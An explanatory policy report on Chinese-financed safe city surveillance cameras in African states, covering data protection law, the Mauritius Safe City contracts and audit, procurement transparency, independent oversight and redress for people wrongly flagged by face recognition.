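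For the five states that had ratified it, the convention prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary and restricts transfers to countries outside the African Union that lack adequate protection, which would include China if its protection is inadequate. Processing biometric data normally needs authorisation from the national data protection authority. A government that processes data for public security or criminal investigations needs a law or regulation adopted after the authority has given its advice. A camera network that rests only on a presidential directive would have difficulty meeting that condition.

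The convention is weakest on public security and criminal prosecution, the areas that matter most for police cameras. It covers both, but subject to exceptions in other laws, so a state can pass a law exempting itself. It also doesn't specify how many days data may be kept, and it creates no court where people under surveillance could complain. It is probably most useful as an argument for better national laws.

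### What the contracts would have to say

The contract terms proposed in the IDS report, as Biometric Update summarises them, state only the aims of keeping data under national control and reducing transfers abroad. A contract would have to turn these aims into duties that a government can enforce.

The supplier's basic duty is to act only on the government's instructions. Kenya already requires a written contract saying so, and a processor that departs from its instructions becomes legally responsible as a controller. The security exemption may remove this requirement for police systems, so the contract should include the duty even where the law doesn't require it.

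Keeping control of the data is harder during maintenance, because engineers need access to repair the system. The government could keep the administrator passwords and encryption keys, open a connection only for a specific repair, record what the engineer does and close the connection afterwards. Where possible, engineers would work with test images instead of real footage. Brian Nougrères lists encrypted footage, restricted entry to the control room and an audit trail of staff access among the existing security measures for camera data in Mauritius. A contract could extend the audit trail to cover the vendor's access.

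A clause on transfers should cover templates, plate logs and watchlists as well as video. It should also name the less obvious ways data can leave the country, such as cloud backups, error reports that contain images, and footage used to train the supplier's software. When the contract ends, the supplier should return the data in a format that another company can read, delete its own copies and hand over control of the system. Otherwise the government may have to renew the contract to keep its records.

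Such clauses offer limited protection because a contract with an African police force does not override the laws of the supplier's home country. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and American law can compel American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Keeping the encryption keys away from the supplier is better protection, because the supplier then cannot hand over the data in readable form.

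The other limit is governments' bargaining power. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the loan-financed packages make governments dependent on vendors in the long term for maintenance, system management and upgrades. A government that cannot run its control room without the supplier will hesitate to cancel the contract over a breach. DFRLab warns that discussions of African agency "romanticize African volition" if they ignore such obstacles. Governments would have the most leverage before they sign, which for the 11 countries mostly means at the next upgrade or renewal.

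### Whom data sovereignty protects

Concern about foreign access to the data is reasonable. DFRLab describes backdoors, hidden ways into hardware or software, as a real risk. Reuters reported in 2020 that the African Union's technology staff had found suspected Chinese hackers copying surveillance video from its headquarters in Addis Ababa. China denied involvement. The servers were in the building's grounds, so storing the footage locally had not prevented the copying.

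In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili counts 16 African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations, and in his subtitle he calls this the "leasing of African sovereignty". The phrase describes the state's dependence well, but citizens may have more to fear from their own government than from its supplier. Huawei staff and the Ugandan state allegedly worked together to hack Robert Kyagulanyi's accounts, and a contract that gave Uganda complete control over its data would not have protected him.

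Critics of data localisation, the requirement to store data inside the country, argue that it helps repressive governments. This objection is weaker for police cameras, because the police can already search the footage and gain little if a copy in Shenzhen is removed. It is much stronger for private records that police might link to the cameras, such as messages, bank payments or taxi journeys. If a foreign company stores these records abroad, police may need its cooperation or a request through a foreign court, whereas they can go in person to a server in the capital.

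The legal grounds for data localisation often have little to do with privacy. Under section 50 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, a minister can require certain processing to be done on servers in the country to protect the state's strategic interests or its revenue. Neither ground requires the minister to consider whether local storage makes people safer from the police.

In a country with independent courts, the government can reasonably combine local storage with warrants and let judges control access. If the courts are not independent, a short retention limit probably protects citizens more than any promise about where footage is stored, because neither a foreign agency nor the local police can search deleted footage. A repressive government will accept local storage much more readily than a short retention limit, because it can present local storage as resistance to foreign control and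 still keep everything.

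## Open procurement and assessment before purchase

A government has the most leverage over its supplier before it signs a contract, which is usually also when the public knows least about the deal. The IDS report recommends transparent procurement for this reason, and Wakabi would add an independent study of the effects on human rights. Both would let people outside the police examine a system before the country commits to paying for it.

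### How governments buy the systems

Chinese companies typically sell cameras and a control room as a package with software, data analysis, training and continuing technical support, Wakabi told CIVICUS. A police force with few engineers has good reason to buy such a package, because a single company is then responsible for making the parts work together. But that company becomes the only one that can easily repair or change the system, so it can charge more for the work.

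The financing often comes with the equipment. Semafor reports the researchers' example of a single loan for cameras and a control centre, in which China Eximbank lends $250 million on condition that the government buys the Chinese equipment. These soft loans charge interest below the market rate. Chinese lenders financed telecommunications in a similar way. Nigeria borrowed $200 million to buy Huawei equipment, and China Eximbank financed a $60.1 million fibre network in Kenya that Huawei won the tender to build, according to a World Bank paper quoted by Data Center Dynamics.

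A conditional loan can still be a good deal. Repaying $100 million in equal yearly instalments over 20 years costs about $6.1 million a year at 2% interest and $8.7 million at 6%. With a 2% loan, a government that would otherwise borrow at 6% could pay about 40% more for the Chinese equipment and still have slightly lower instalments. But without competing bids, which the loan condition discourages, the government can't tell whether the mark-up is 10% or 100%.

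Dependence on the supplier also makes later safeguards harder to introduce. Suppose parliament passes a camera law three years after the purchase. The software now has to refuse face searches without a warrant number, delete unmatched number plates and keep a log that inspectors can read. If only the original supplier can make these changes, it can charge heavily for them or take years. Cancelling the contract would shut down the control room, and the government would still owe the debt. It would be much cheaper to include these functions in the original specifications, even if no law requires them yet.

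### Who lends the money

Accounts of the report disagree about whether the lenders were private Chinese banks, as ADF Magazine says, or state-linked, as Wakabi says. The loan records support Wakabi. The lender for Mauritius, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*, was a state-owned policy bank, one that lends to further its government's aims. China Development Bank, the recorded lender for Zambia's 2013 contract, is another. Private banks may have taken part in some of the other countries, but "private" is wrong as a general description.

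The loans can add to this secrecy. According to Devex's *How does China lend*, nearly all of the 100 Chinese loan contracts in one study had strict non-disclosure terms. The exceptions were for countries whose laws require publication, which is how the researchers obtained the contracts. The sample therefore doesn't show how many countries publish their loans, but it does show that Chinese lenders will sign with governments that must publish them. An African parliament could pass such a law without asking China to change anything.

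### The Mauritius Safe City project

Much of the Mauritian deal is now public, mostly because auditors and opposition politicians kept asking about it. In *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, Kasenally reconstructed the deal's origins from interviews with politicians, journalists and civil society groups.

The police already had a Chinese-financed camera system, but AidData reports that staff had to sort through all its videos by hand. Officials were discussing an upgrade when, in 2015, Huawei submitted an unsolicited bid to build a complete safe city. Kasenally learned of the bid from an unnamed insider. AidData also records it, but may have relied on Kasenally's account. The public first heard of the project in the 2016–17 budget, which announced smart cameras "on a pilot basis". The pilot grew into a plan for 4,000 cameras, a command centre, a new police radio network and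 4,500 smartphones.

Cabinet took its decision on 15 December 2017, and four days later the police signed two 20-year leases with the partly state-owned Mauritius Telecom. The government held no competitive tender. It used a clause that exempts purchases from the procurement act if the Prime Minister determines that they protect national security or defence.

The payment terms became public through the National Audit Office, whose findings appeared in L’Express' *Rapport de l’Audit- Safe City* (2021).

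| Part of the deal | Payments by the government (US$, before value added tax) | Total (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and command centre | 13 million in advance, then 16.6 million a year for 7 years and 21.6 million a year for 13 years | 410 |
| Steel poles, added in October 2018 | 714,000 a year for 12 years, then 95,000 a year | 9.3 |
| Police radios | About 2.3 million a year for 20 years | 46 |
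| All three | | 465.3 |

The two original leases total $456 million, the same figure as in the IDS report, so that figure seems to include the radios and leave out the poles. The advance was about 3% of the camera lease, so most of that money was still to be paid after the signing.

Mauritius Telecom borrowed $73.7 million from China Eximbank in April 2018 to help pay Huawei. The loan runs for 20 years at 2% interest, with no repayments for the first seven, and the government guaranteed it. Repayment with interest would come to about $94 million even if the company had drawn all the money on the first day. That is a fifth of what the government agreed to pay in rent. China Eximbank's export credits typically cover 85% of a project's cost, according to SAIS-CARI's *Research Guidebook* (2020). If this loan covered the same share, Huawei's contract was worth roughly $87 million.

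The remaining rent has to cover the network, two decades of maintenance and Mauritius Telecom's profit. The price may be fair, but the auditor received no evidence that anyone had checked. The yearly camera rent rises by $5 million after seven years, about when the company has to start repaying some $5.7 million of the loan each year. The government is probably paying off the loan through the rent, as the opposition MP Osman Mahomed suspected in 2018.

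Mahomed had trouble getting this confirmed in parliament. In an interview with L'Express, *In the Safe City project, things are being done on the sly* (2018), he said his question about the terms of the guarantee was first on the Prime Minister's list until the speaker moved it to the end, for a different minister to answer if time allowed. Mahomed withdrew and resubmitted it, because otherwise no member could have asked it again for three months. By then another minister had given parliament enough detail for Mahomed to estimate the rent at about Rs 15 billion over 20 years. The government still had not explained to parliament how it had chosen Mauritius Telecom or whether anyone had studied the project's feasibility.

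The police let audit staff see only extracts of the leases because of a non-disclosure clause, although the constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all records relating to the public accounts. *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers of the Director*, a legal column by Lex in the Mauritius Times, quotes the clause, which barred either party from passing the other's "Proprietary Information" to third parties without written permission. The police could therefore have asked Mauritius Telecom for permission, and it's doubtful that the clause covered the price.

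The Prime Minister replied that the auditor should have asked the Attorney General for advice. Lex objects that the provision the Prime Minister cited covers questions about legislation, and a lease is not legislation. The audit office thought the clause's constitutionality "questionable". That seems too mild, because any department could escape an audit if it could sign a contract that kept the auditor out.

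The secrecy also hid practical problems. The auditor could not verify payments of about Rs 760 million because documents were missing. By January 2021, a year and a half after the planned completion date, the police had tested the cameras at only 756 of 2,000 sites and opened one of seven local command centres. Some cameras had serial numbers that did not match the specifications. Police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom held the footage, but the company said a government data centre held it. The agreement on hosting the servers was still unfinished.

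One of Kasenally's sources blames corruption for the secrecy, but Kasenally does not establish that anyone took a bribe. The documented failures are serious even if no one did. The government let a supplier propose the project, skipped the tender and signed a 20-year contract without showing that the price was fair, although the country has a functioning parliament and an independent auditor.

The system is still growing under a new government. The 2025–26 budget extended the cameras to traffic offences, according to allAfrica's *Mauritius*. In July 2026 the government was considering using AI to detect some of these offences automatically. Assadullah Durbarry, a lawyer interviewed in Le Défi Media Group's *Safe City et intelligence artificielle*, wanted clear rules on the data. He asked what the AI was for, since road safety also depends on lighting, signs and the state of the roads.

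The same month, allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026) reported that Mauritius Telecom was writing technical specifications for a possible extension to pedestrian underpasses, which the existing system was not designed for. The company knows the system best, but it also stands to profit from a larger one. In August 2026 the politician Dev Sunassy asked the Financial Crimes Commission to investigate the renewal of the contract for software and servers. According to Le Mauricien's *FCC*, Sunassy alleges that the authorities chose the higher of two bids, which differed by about Rs 700 million. The allegation is unproven, and a more expensive bid can be the better one. If there were two bidders, the renewal was more competitive than the original purchase.

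### What governments should publish

"Transparency" is easy to promise, so a procurement law should list the documents. The public needs most of them before the government signs.

| Document | What the government would publish | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | The problem to solve, the specifications, the bidders and the reasons for the choice | Rival bids until the deadline, and genuine trade secrets |
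| Contract | The full text with later changes, including maintenance duties and ways to end it early | Network diagrams, passwords and staff names |
| Price | Yearly costs for cameras, software, control room, training and maintenance | Nothing after the award |
| Loan terms | Lender, interest, repayment dates, guarantees and any duty to buy particular equipment | Nothing |
| Technical capabilities | Every recognition function, test results and each linked database | Unrepaired security flaws |
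| Camera locations | A map of openly mounted cameras, or at least the number in each district | Hidden cameras in a current investigation, and cameras inside military sites |
| Rules of use | Who may search, for what reasons and with whose approval | Names on watchlists and details of current operations |

Camera locations are the hardest case for disclosure. Police can argue that a complete map would help a robber plan an escape route, but anyone can see a camera on a pole, and cameras deter crime only if people know about them. Publishing the number of cameras in each district would help a robber very little and would let researchers test suspicions like the one about opposition areas in Mozambique.

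The case for hiding prices and loan terms is much weaker, because criminals gain nothing from knowing the interest rate, and taxpayers have to repay the loan. The auditor and a parliamentary committee should see in full whatever the government withholds from the public, so that the police don't decide for themselves which of their secrets are legitimate.

Even partial publication helps identify suppliers. The Institute of Development Studies' *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023) identified suppliers to five countries partly from procurement notices and export licence portals. Some of the missing information about an African purchase may therefore be available from the exporter's government.

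### How a human rights impact assessment works

A human rights impact assessment is a study, made before a government buys or switches on a system, of which rights the system would affect and whether the government can avoid the harm. It is broader than a data protection assessment, which mainly examines how an organisation handles personal information. In a hypothetical city whose police want 2,000 smart cameras to fight robbery, it could proceed as follows:

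1. The police define the problem. "Crime" is too vague, so they supply records of where and when robberies happen. Most turn out to occur after dark at five bus stations.
2. The assessors describe the whole system, including the databases it would search and everyone with access.
3. They find out who could be harmed. They interview traders, passengers, journalists and opposition members, in private where people fear the police.
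4. They compare alternatives, such as lighting, patrols or ordinary cameras at the five stations.
5. They rate each harm by how likely and severe it is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. A wrongful stop may last ten minutes, but people may avoid protests for years.
6. They recommend changes and state which harms would remain.
7. They publish the study, and the government explains in writing whether it will buy the system, change it or drop it.
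8. They repeat the exercise after a year, and before the police add any new function.

The fourth step of the study is the most likely to change the purchase, because ordinary cameras at five stations would probably cost far less than a citywide network. It should come before the loan offer if possible, since a cheap loan for 2,000 cameras makes a plan for 40 cameras seem too small.

Independent assessment is difficult to arrange because an assessor paid by the police or the vendor has a reason to approve the project, and a consultant who advises against a project may not get the next job. Parliament or a human rights commission could choose the assessor and pay them from a fixed share of the project budget, whatever they conclude.

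CMS reports that none of the 11 governments made such an assessment before buying. Some may have done so in secret, but an assessment that only the police had read would not have let anyone else challenge the purchase.

For these countries, a first assessment would come too late to prevent the original purchase. A government that owes rent for another decade is unlikely to remove its cameras because of a critical study. But assessors could learn more from a running system than from a proposal. They could examine how many alerts were false, which crimes the searches were for and whether searches increased around protests. This would require access to the logs, and a government with something to hide would refuse to give it.

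The study could also influence decisions that are still open, such as whether Mauritius adds AI to its traffic cameras. A law could forbid renewals, extensions and new recognition functions until the government has published an assessment. Police could keep their existing systems, but the requirement would eventually apply to those too, because software and servers need replacing every few years.

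### American laws that require public approval

Local governments in the United States have tried a stricter version of these safeguards. Santa Clara County, California, passed an early law in 2016, and cities including Seattle, Oakland and San Diego have adopted similar ones. Police generally have to publish a technology's purpose, cost and rules of use, then get the elected council's approval after a public hearing.

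San Diego's experience is the most relevant to smart cities. In 2016 the city council approved street lights that would save energy and collect traffic data. The lights also had cameras, which the police began using in investigations in 2018. Many residents learned of this only in 2019. Police searched the footage after protests in 2020. The mayor switched the cameras off that year, and in 2022 the council passed a law requiring approval for surveillance technology.

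The police returned in 2023 with a proposal for 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. The city's privacy board advised against it, but the council approved it. The new law had not stopped the cameras, but this time residents knew what the city was buying. The city had too many existing technologies to review by the law's original deadline, so the council extended the deadline and later narrowed the law.

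Compliance elsewhere has been uneven. New York City's law requires the police to publish policies on their surveillance technologies but doesn't require an approval vote. In 2022, the police department's inspector general found that many of these policies used generic language and that some grouped different technologies together. San Francisco police officers asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them despite the city's ban on the technology, the Washington Post reported in 2024. That year, the city's voters also let the police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before legislators approve a policy for it.

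Some activists oppose approval laws altogether. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that wants to abolish police surveillance, argues that these laws legitimise it, an objection similar to Jili's. Seattle's council gave critics an example in 2024, when it approved police cameras and a real-time crime centre over the objections of the city's own surveillance working group. The police could then cite a democratic vote as well as a finished review.

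Councils seldom refuse, as the critics say, but the result was worse when San Diego bought its first cameras without such a law, because people could not object to something they didn't know about. In the 11 African countries, the duty to publish would probably be more useful than the vote. A ruling party with a large majority would win the vote easily, but a published contract could still help an auditor, a journalist or a judge. The law has to specify in detail what must be published, or African police forces will be able to publish policies as generic as New York's.

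### Exporters, lenders and donors

The export controls that Wakabi proposes would usually require exporters to get a licence, which officials can refuse if the buyer is likely to use the product for repression. Since 2021, European Union rules have let authorities require a licence even for surveillance products that are not on the control list. However, this power covers only products designed for covert surveillance, so openly mounted street cameras may fall outside it.

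China matters most because it is the main supplier. Its 2020 export control law centres on China's own security and interests, so officials have little reason to block a sale over the risk that an African government might track protesters. If only Western governments refused licences, buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers. A Western country's refusal would still keep its own companies from contributing to abuse, and could matter for specialised software, but it would rarely stop a police force from getting cameras.

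Lenders could have more influence because there are fewer of them. Besides the Mauritian system, China Eximbank financed safe city projects in Tajikistan and the Philippines, according to AidData. It lent $257.9 million for the first phase of the Philippine project (AidData, *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 1*). A change in this bank's conditions would therefore affect purchases in both Africa and Asia.

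The bank would also have time to enforce its conditions. Mauritius Telecom owed it $22 million in June 2018 and $65 million three years later, so the bank evidently lent the money in stages. A lender could withhold each instalment until the government had published the contract, an impact assessment and the rules of use. China Eximbank has shown no sign of wanting this, and it has an obvious reason not to, since it exists partly to promote Chinese exports.

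Suppliers could do their own human rights impact assessments. According to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026), the African Commission's Resolution 630 of 2025 gives technology companies guidance on doing these transparently. A supplier knows its software's capabilities better than an outside assessor does, but it earns money only if the sale goes ahead. Its assessment could supply technical facts to an independent one, but shouldn't replace it.

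Donors have little control over a camera contract that a Chinese bank finances, but they could pay for independent assessments and for training auditors to read technology contracts. They could also attach conditions to their own related projects. A donor that helps build a national identity register, for example, could require a legal ban on connecting it to street cameras without a judge's approval. The government might break a promise to pass the ban once the money arrived, so the donor would do better to get the ban in force before the first payment.

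## Independent oversight and redress

The IDS report proposes a monitoring body outside the government, police and judiciary, and an easy route to a remedy for people whom surveillance has harmed. It does so because a published contract shows what a government has bought, but not how the police use it. An officer in a control room can search for a journalist, an opposition candidate or a former girlfriend in seconds without that person noticing.

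### How to tell whether an overseer is independent

Laws that create an oversight body usually call it independent, so the word proves little. Five features are easier to check:

1. More than one institution chooses the head, who serves a fixed term and can lose the job only for reasons that the law lists.
2. Parliament sets the budget, and the ministry that runs the cameras cannot cut it.
3. Inspectors can enter the control room without notice and read the search logs themselves.
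4. The body can order the police to delete data or switch off a function, and the police must obey unless a court overturns the order.
5. The body publishes its findings on a fixed date, without asking a minister.

Protection from dismissal would make a commissioner independent, but the commissioner would still be badly informed if the police chose which logs to provide. An inspector with full access but no power to give orders or publish findings could only raise concerns with the police chief.

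The Open Government Partnership (2021) uses similar criteria for data protection regulators, including budget, security of tenure and powers to investigate and sanction. Many African regulators fall short of them. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* finds that the law protects the regulator's head against undue removal in 11 countries, fails to do so in another 11 and is ambiguous in 14. Internews (2022), which brought together regulators from Africa and Latin America, reports that many of these bodies sit inside, or are funded by, the ministries they oversee. *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa* cites a count in which 15 of 32 countries with data protection laws had not yet set up a regulator.

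### The Kenyan and Mauritian regulators

Kenya and Mauritius both have working data protection authorities. MISA's *Comparative appointment processes of data protection authorities* describes how Kenya appoints its commissioner, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a privacy think tank, reports the budget forecast for the commissioner's office. Most of the other entries below are based on the two countries' data protection acts.

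| Feature | Kenya | Mauritius |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Public Service Commission interviews candidates and sends the President three names. The President's choice needs the National Assembly's approval. | The commissioner is a civil servant. |
| Term | Six years, not renewable | The act sets no fixed term. |
| Budget | In 2022 the office expected to be 76% short of what it needed. | The office depends on the state budget. |
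| Access | The office can demand information and search premises with a warrant. | The office can demand information and search premises with a warrant. |
| Orders | Binding enforcement notices and fines | Binding enforcement notices |
| Publication | An annual report reaches the National Assembly through a ministry. | An annual report goes to the National Assembly. |

Kenya's appointment process makes it harder for a President to install a compliant commissioner. The President must choose from three candidates ranked by another body, and parliament must approve the choice. But the office is short of money. With a quarter of the resources it needs, it would probably deal with lenders and schools before sending engineers into a police control room. The resource forecast is four years old, but *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, a comparison of the two countries' regulators, still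 describes enforcement as inconsistent and short of capacity.

In Mauritius, the main problem is that the Prime Minister can exempt data from any part of the act on security grounds. Sarah Chiumbu, in *Factors influencing public oversight of digital surveillance for intelligence purposes*, notes that the code of practice for the Safe City system applies this clause to camera data. An exemption could therefore remove the commissioner's powers to inspect the cameras and give orders about them. The Prime Minister usually also heads the ministry responsible for the police, and so has both the power to prevent an inspection and more reason than any other politician to avoid one.

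IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation* reports that Bridget Andere of the digital rights group Access Now named exemptions and regulators' lack of independence as the two main obstacles to data protection in Africa. Paradigm Initiative, another digital rights organisation, complained that African regulators kept their activities hidden while European ones published theirs, according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*.

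Mauritius's data protection commissioner said that the European Union would assess in 2026 whether the country protects data as well as EU members do, according to Biometric Update's *There's no digital ID without data protection*. EU law requires such an assessment to consider the regulator's independence and the security services' access to data. European officials could therefore ask about the Prime Minister's exemptions, and the government would have a reason to answer if it wants European business.

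### What other overseers can see

Data protection authorities are only one option. Each type of overseer has its own view of a camera system.

| Body | What it can see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | How long the police keep data and who has access | Anything that a security exemption covers |
| Parliamentary committee | Budgets, contracts and the answers of ministers and police chiefs | Individual searches, and abuses that the majority would rather not find |
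| Specialist inspector | Search logs, alerts, watchlists and the control room at work | How surveillance affects people outside the control room |
| Human rights commission | Testimony from people whom the police stopped or frightened | Searches that nobody noticed, and technical faults |

Parliaments are poorly placed to oversee surveillance. Wakabi told CIVICUS that they rarely know how the systems operate, how the police store the data or who has access to it. A judge who approves searches sees only the requests that police submit. The specialist inspector is probably the most useful of the four for overseeing cameras, because an inspector who checks the logs can also find searches for which nobody sought approval. Kenya's Independent Policing Oversight Authority already investigates complaints against the police, particularly over deaths and serious injuries. It could take on this work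 if it had engineers and a legal right to the logs.

Routine inspections would not have to be expensive. Suppose the police run 10,000 face searches in a month, and 5% of them lack the required warrant. An inspector who picks 60 searches at random and asks for each warrant has about a 95% chance of catching at least one unlawful search, since the chance that all 60 have warrants is 0.95^60, or about 5%.

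Random checks are much worse at finding rare abuses. If ten of the 10,000 searches were for opposition politicians, a sample of 60 would have only a 6% chance of including one. The inspector should also check the whole log for searches targeting politicians, journalists and activists. Either check works only if the software records every search automatically and immediately sends the inspector a copy, because an officer who could edit the log would remove the improper searches.

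### Public oversight in eight southern African countries

A president who controls parliament and the courts may also be able to find a friendly inspector, even if the law requires the inspector to be independent. The best evidence on this comes from a research project led by Jane Duncan at the University of Glasgow, which studies "public oversight", in which journalists, campaigners, lawyers and other citizens hold intelligence agencies to account. According to the University of Glasgow, the four-year project led to "Watching the Watchers", a special issue of the *Journal of Contemporary African Studies*.

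*Democratising spy watching* (Duncan and Munoriyarwa, 2026) collects the project's case studies from Angola, Botswana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Mauritius, Mozambique and Zimbabwe are also in the IDS report.

In *Making the case for public oversight of intelligence-driven surveillance*, Duncan and Munoriyarwa explain that local researchers chose events that had caused public controversy over surveillance. They generally planned to interview people involved, hold focus groups with activists and analyse documents and news coverage. The countries have similar histories of colonialism and intelligence abuse, which makes it easier to look for differences that could explain why oversight worked in some and failed in others.

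The successes came through courts and public campaigns. In 2015 Angolan intelligence officers secretly filmed a group that met to read about non-violent resistance, and prosecutors used the recordings at the trial of 17 activists. After an international campaign, the Supreme Court released the activists conditionally, and an amnesty followed. In Botswana, journalists, trade unions and rights groups made the government weaken a 2022 bill that would have allowed interception without a warrant. In Namibia, the intelligence service went to court to stop a newspaper from reporting on corruption within the service, lost, and accepted the decision.

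Duncan and Munoriyarwa conclude in *Current trajectories and future challenges for public oversight* that official bodies other than courts barely contributed to these successes. Campaigns did better when judges were independent and intelligence agencies obeyed them. They also did better when technical experts worked with popular movements, when foreign media or organisations took an interest, and when politicians feared that rivals in their own party were spying on them.

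People were also easier to mobilise when surveillance affected them directly. Many Congolese had to pay a charge linked to a mobile phone register, and campaigners defeated it, while the surveillance of prominent Zimbabweans caused little outcry. Cameras are a difficult case because they film everyone, but nobody is billed for them directly. Campaigners might get further by talking about the cost, which in Mauritius is about $360 per inhabitant over the life of the leases.

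The study is limited as evidence about cameras because it concerns intelligence agencies more than police. It also starts from known controversies, so it misses abuses that nobody discovered, which probably makes public oversight look more effective than it is. The researchers also cannot isolate what caused a success, because they studied only eight countries, which differ in many ways.

### The Mauritian identity card

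The University of Glasgow's *Mauritius case study* describes the campaign against the country's smart identity card as arguably the project's most impressive example. In 2013 the government introduced a card that stored biometric data on a chip, and it planned to keep the data in a central database as well. The parliamentary opposition criticised how the government had arranged the card scheme but told parliament it had "no quarrel" with the proposals.

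Lalit, a left-wing party without seats in parliament, did object. Chiumbu says it compared the card to the passes that indentured labourers had to carry under British rule. It worked with about 18 other organisations, took leaflets to workplaces and went door to door. The computer specialist Ish Sookun exposed weaknesses in how the government stored the data, and a hard disk with biometric data disappeared from a government building. As the campaign grew, opposition leaders turned against the card, made it an election issue and won a landslide in December 2014.

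In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could collect fingerprints for the cards but could not keep them in a central database, because the storage was not secure enough and no judge controlled the use of the data. The government then limited storage to the cards and had the central copies deleted.

Chiumbu explains this result with political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. The database was the problem, experts had proposed alternatives to it, and an election was approaching. Chiumbu also credits lasting features of Mauritian society, such as active civic groups, trusted courts and the memory of colonial passes. This account seems plausible, but the study has no interviews because the University of Mauritius's ethics committee considered the research too "sensitive". It relies on published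 material, much of it from Lalit, which had a strong incentive to emphasise its own part in the victory.

Pravind Jugnauth, who had gone to court over the database as an opposition politician, became Prime Minister in January 2017. That December his cabinet approved the Safe City cameras. This suggests that politicians find it easier to oppose surveillance when they could be its targets than when they control it.

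Chiumbu writes that protests also led the government to scale down the Safe City project, but Mauritius ended up with slightly more cameras than it had planned. Public resistance had a clearer effect in 2021, when the government shelved a proposal to decrypt social media traffic after more than 1,500 public responses. The same year, parliament passed a cybercrime law despite protests.

BTI (2026), a country report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes a severe deterioration in civil liberties in Mauritius before the 2024 election, including an attempt to block social media during the campaign. EU SEE (2026), which monitors conditions for civil society, finds that Mauritius still scores 87 out of 100 on Freedom House's 2026 index of political rights and civil liberties but lacks comprehensive safeguards for digital rights.

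### Whether public pressure can replace strong institutions

The Glasgow findings support much of the sceptic's objection. Ministers, parliamentary committees and ombuds offices did little to restrain surveillance, though Duncan and Munoriyarwa note that they typically lacked the money, powers or political will. This is good evidence that weak official bodies fail, but the study contains no clear example of an inspector with full access to the logs, so it does not show that one would fail too.

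Public pressure can partly make up for weak formal oversight, but it also depends on institutions, so it works best in countries where formal oversight is also most likely to succeed. The Mauritian campaign had a court willing to rule against the government and an election the government could lose. In Angola, where the courts were weaker, foreign attention led to the activists' release but did not change the intelligence services. In Mozambique and Zimbabwe, where ruling parties control most institutions, the researchers found no real breakthrough.

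An oversight body that is too timid to confront the police can still help outsiders do so, although this would achieve little in a country that jails journalists. A law could require the body to publish the number of searches, warrants and wrongful stops every three months, so that journalists would not have to wait for a leak. It could also let organisations complain on behalf of people who are afraid to come forward, and protect control room staff who report abuse. Such insiders can be valuable. In Botswana, sources in the intelligence service warned journalists that they were under surveillance.

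### From an unnoticed search to a remedy

To obtain redress, a person has to learn of the surveillance, have standing (the legal right to bring a case), obtain evidence and win an effective remedy.

The hardest part of seeking redress is often finding out that the surveillance happened. The South African journalist Sam Sole learned that the state had intercepted his calls from a transcript in the papers of another court case. His organisation, amaBhungane, challenged the interception law, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court found the law invalid, partly because it did not require the state to tell people afterwards that it had monitored them. Police who use cameras could notify the person they searched for but not everyone who walks past, so they should also put up signs and publish the number of scans.

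Standing is hard to establish if claimants must prove that the police searched for them in particular. But under the Mauritian constitution, Chiumbu explains, people can go to the Supreme Court if the state is likely to violate their rights, even if it has not done so yet. This is why the activist Maharajah Madhewoo could challenge the identity card after refusing to apply for one. Under the same rule, someone who passes a recognition camera every day should have a reasonable chance of being heard.

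The police hold nearly all the evidence, and short retention limits can destroy the proof of an unlawful search. To solve this, the law could require police to delete footage after, say, 30 days but keep the record of who searched for whom, when and why for several years. If the police could not produce that record, the court could presume that the claimant was right.

The remedy has to fit the harm. A person put on a watchlist by mistake needs a correction, someone whom the police tracked for political reasons needs the data deleted, and someone who spent a week in jail because of a false match needs compensation. Redress also has to be quick, because someone who has lost a job after a wrongful arrest cannot wait years for it as an activist can. Madhewoo took his case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which ruled in March 2021 that keeping fingerprints on the cards violated his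 privacy too, because a thief could copy them from a lost card. The committee asked Mauritius to give him an effective remedy, more than seven years after the government had introduced the card.

### What the 11 countries offer

The IDS report, as quoted by ADF Magazine, finds that all 11 countries lack adequate means of redress, though some routes exist. Kenya's data protection act provides for compensation, including for distress, and Mauritians can bring a constitutional challenge, as Madhewoo did. But security exemptions may block complaints to the regulator about the police, and going to court takes money and evidence that few people have.

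The problem also occurs outside Africa. INCLO found that police in 13 countries used surveillance technology on protesters without the necessary safeguards, often leaving protesters with no legal recourse.

Vumacam, which runs a private camera network in Johannesburg, sued the city's roads agency in 2020 for holding up its permits for more cameras. The agency had raised concerns about spying, but the High Court ruled for the company because the agency, whose job was to manage roads, had no power to refuse permits on that ground. An overseer with a legal duty to protect privacy would have been in a stronger position.

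### False alerts and the people they affect

Even a system that nobody abuses can harm many people. Suppose a city's cameras scan a million faces a day, and the police are looking for 100 people who each pass a camera once. The software raises a false alert for one innocent scan in 1,000, the same rate as in the earlier example of a 1,000-face watchlist.

- True alerts: at most 100
- False alerts: 999,900 ÷ 1,000, or about 1,000

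About ten of every 11 alerts would be false, as in that example. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that its system handled 99.9% of innocent faces correctly. Masaar's *Redress and Remedy* argues more generally that AI can make wrong decisions even when it works as designed, usually on a larger scale than people would.

Officers in the control room should reject most false alerts when they compare the pictures. But even if they rejected 95% of them, the police would still stop 50 innocent people a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If one in 100 of those people complained, the overseer would receive about 180 complaints a year. Few complaints would therefore be poor evidence that the system worked well.

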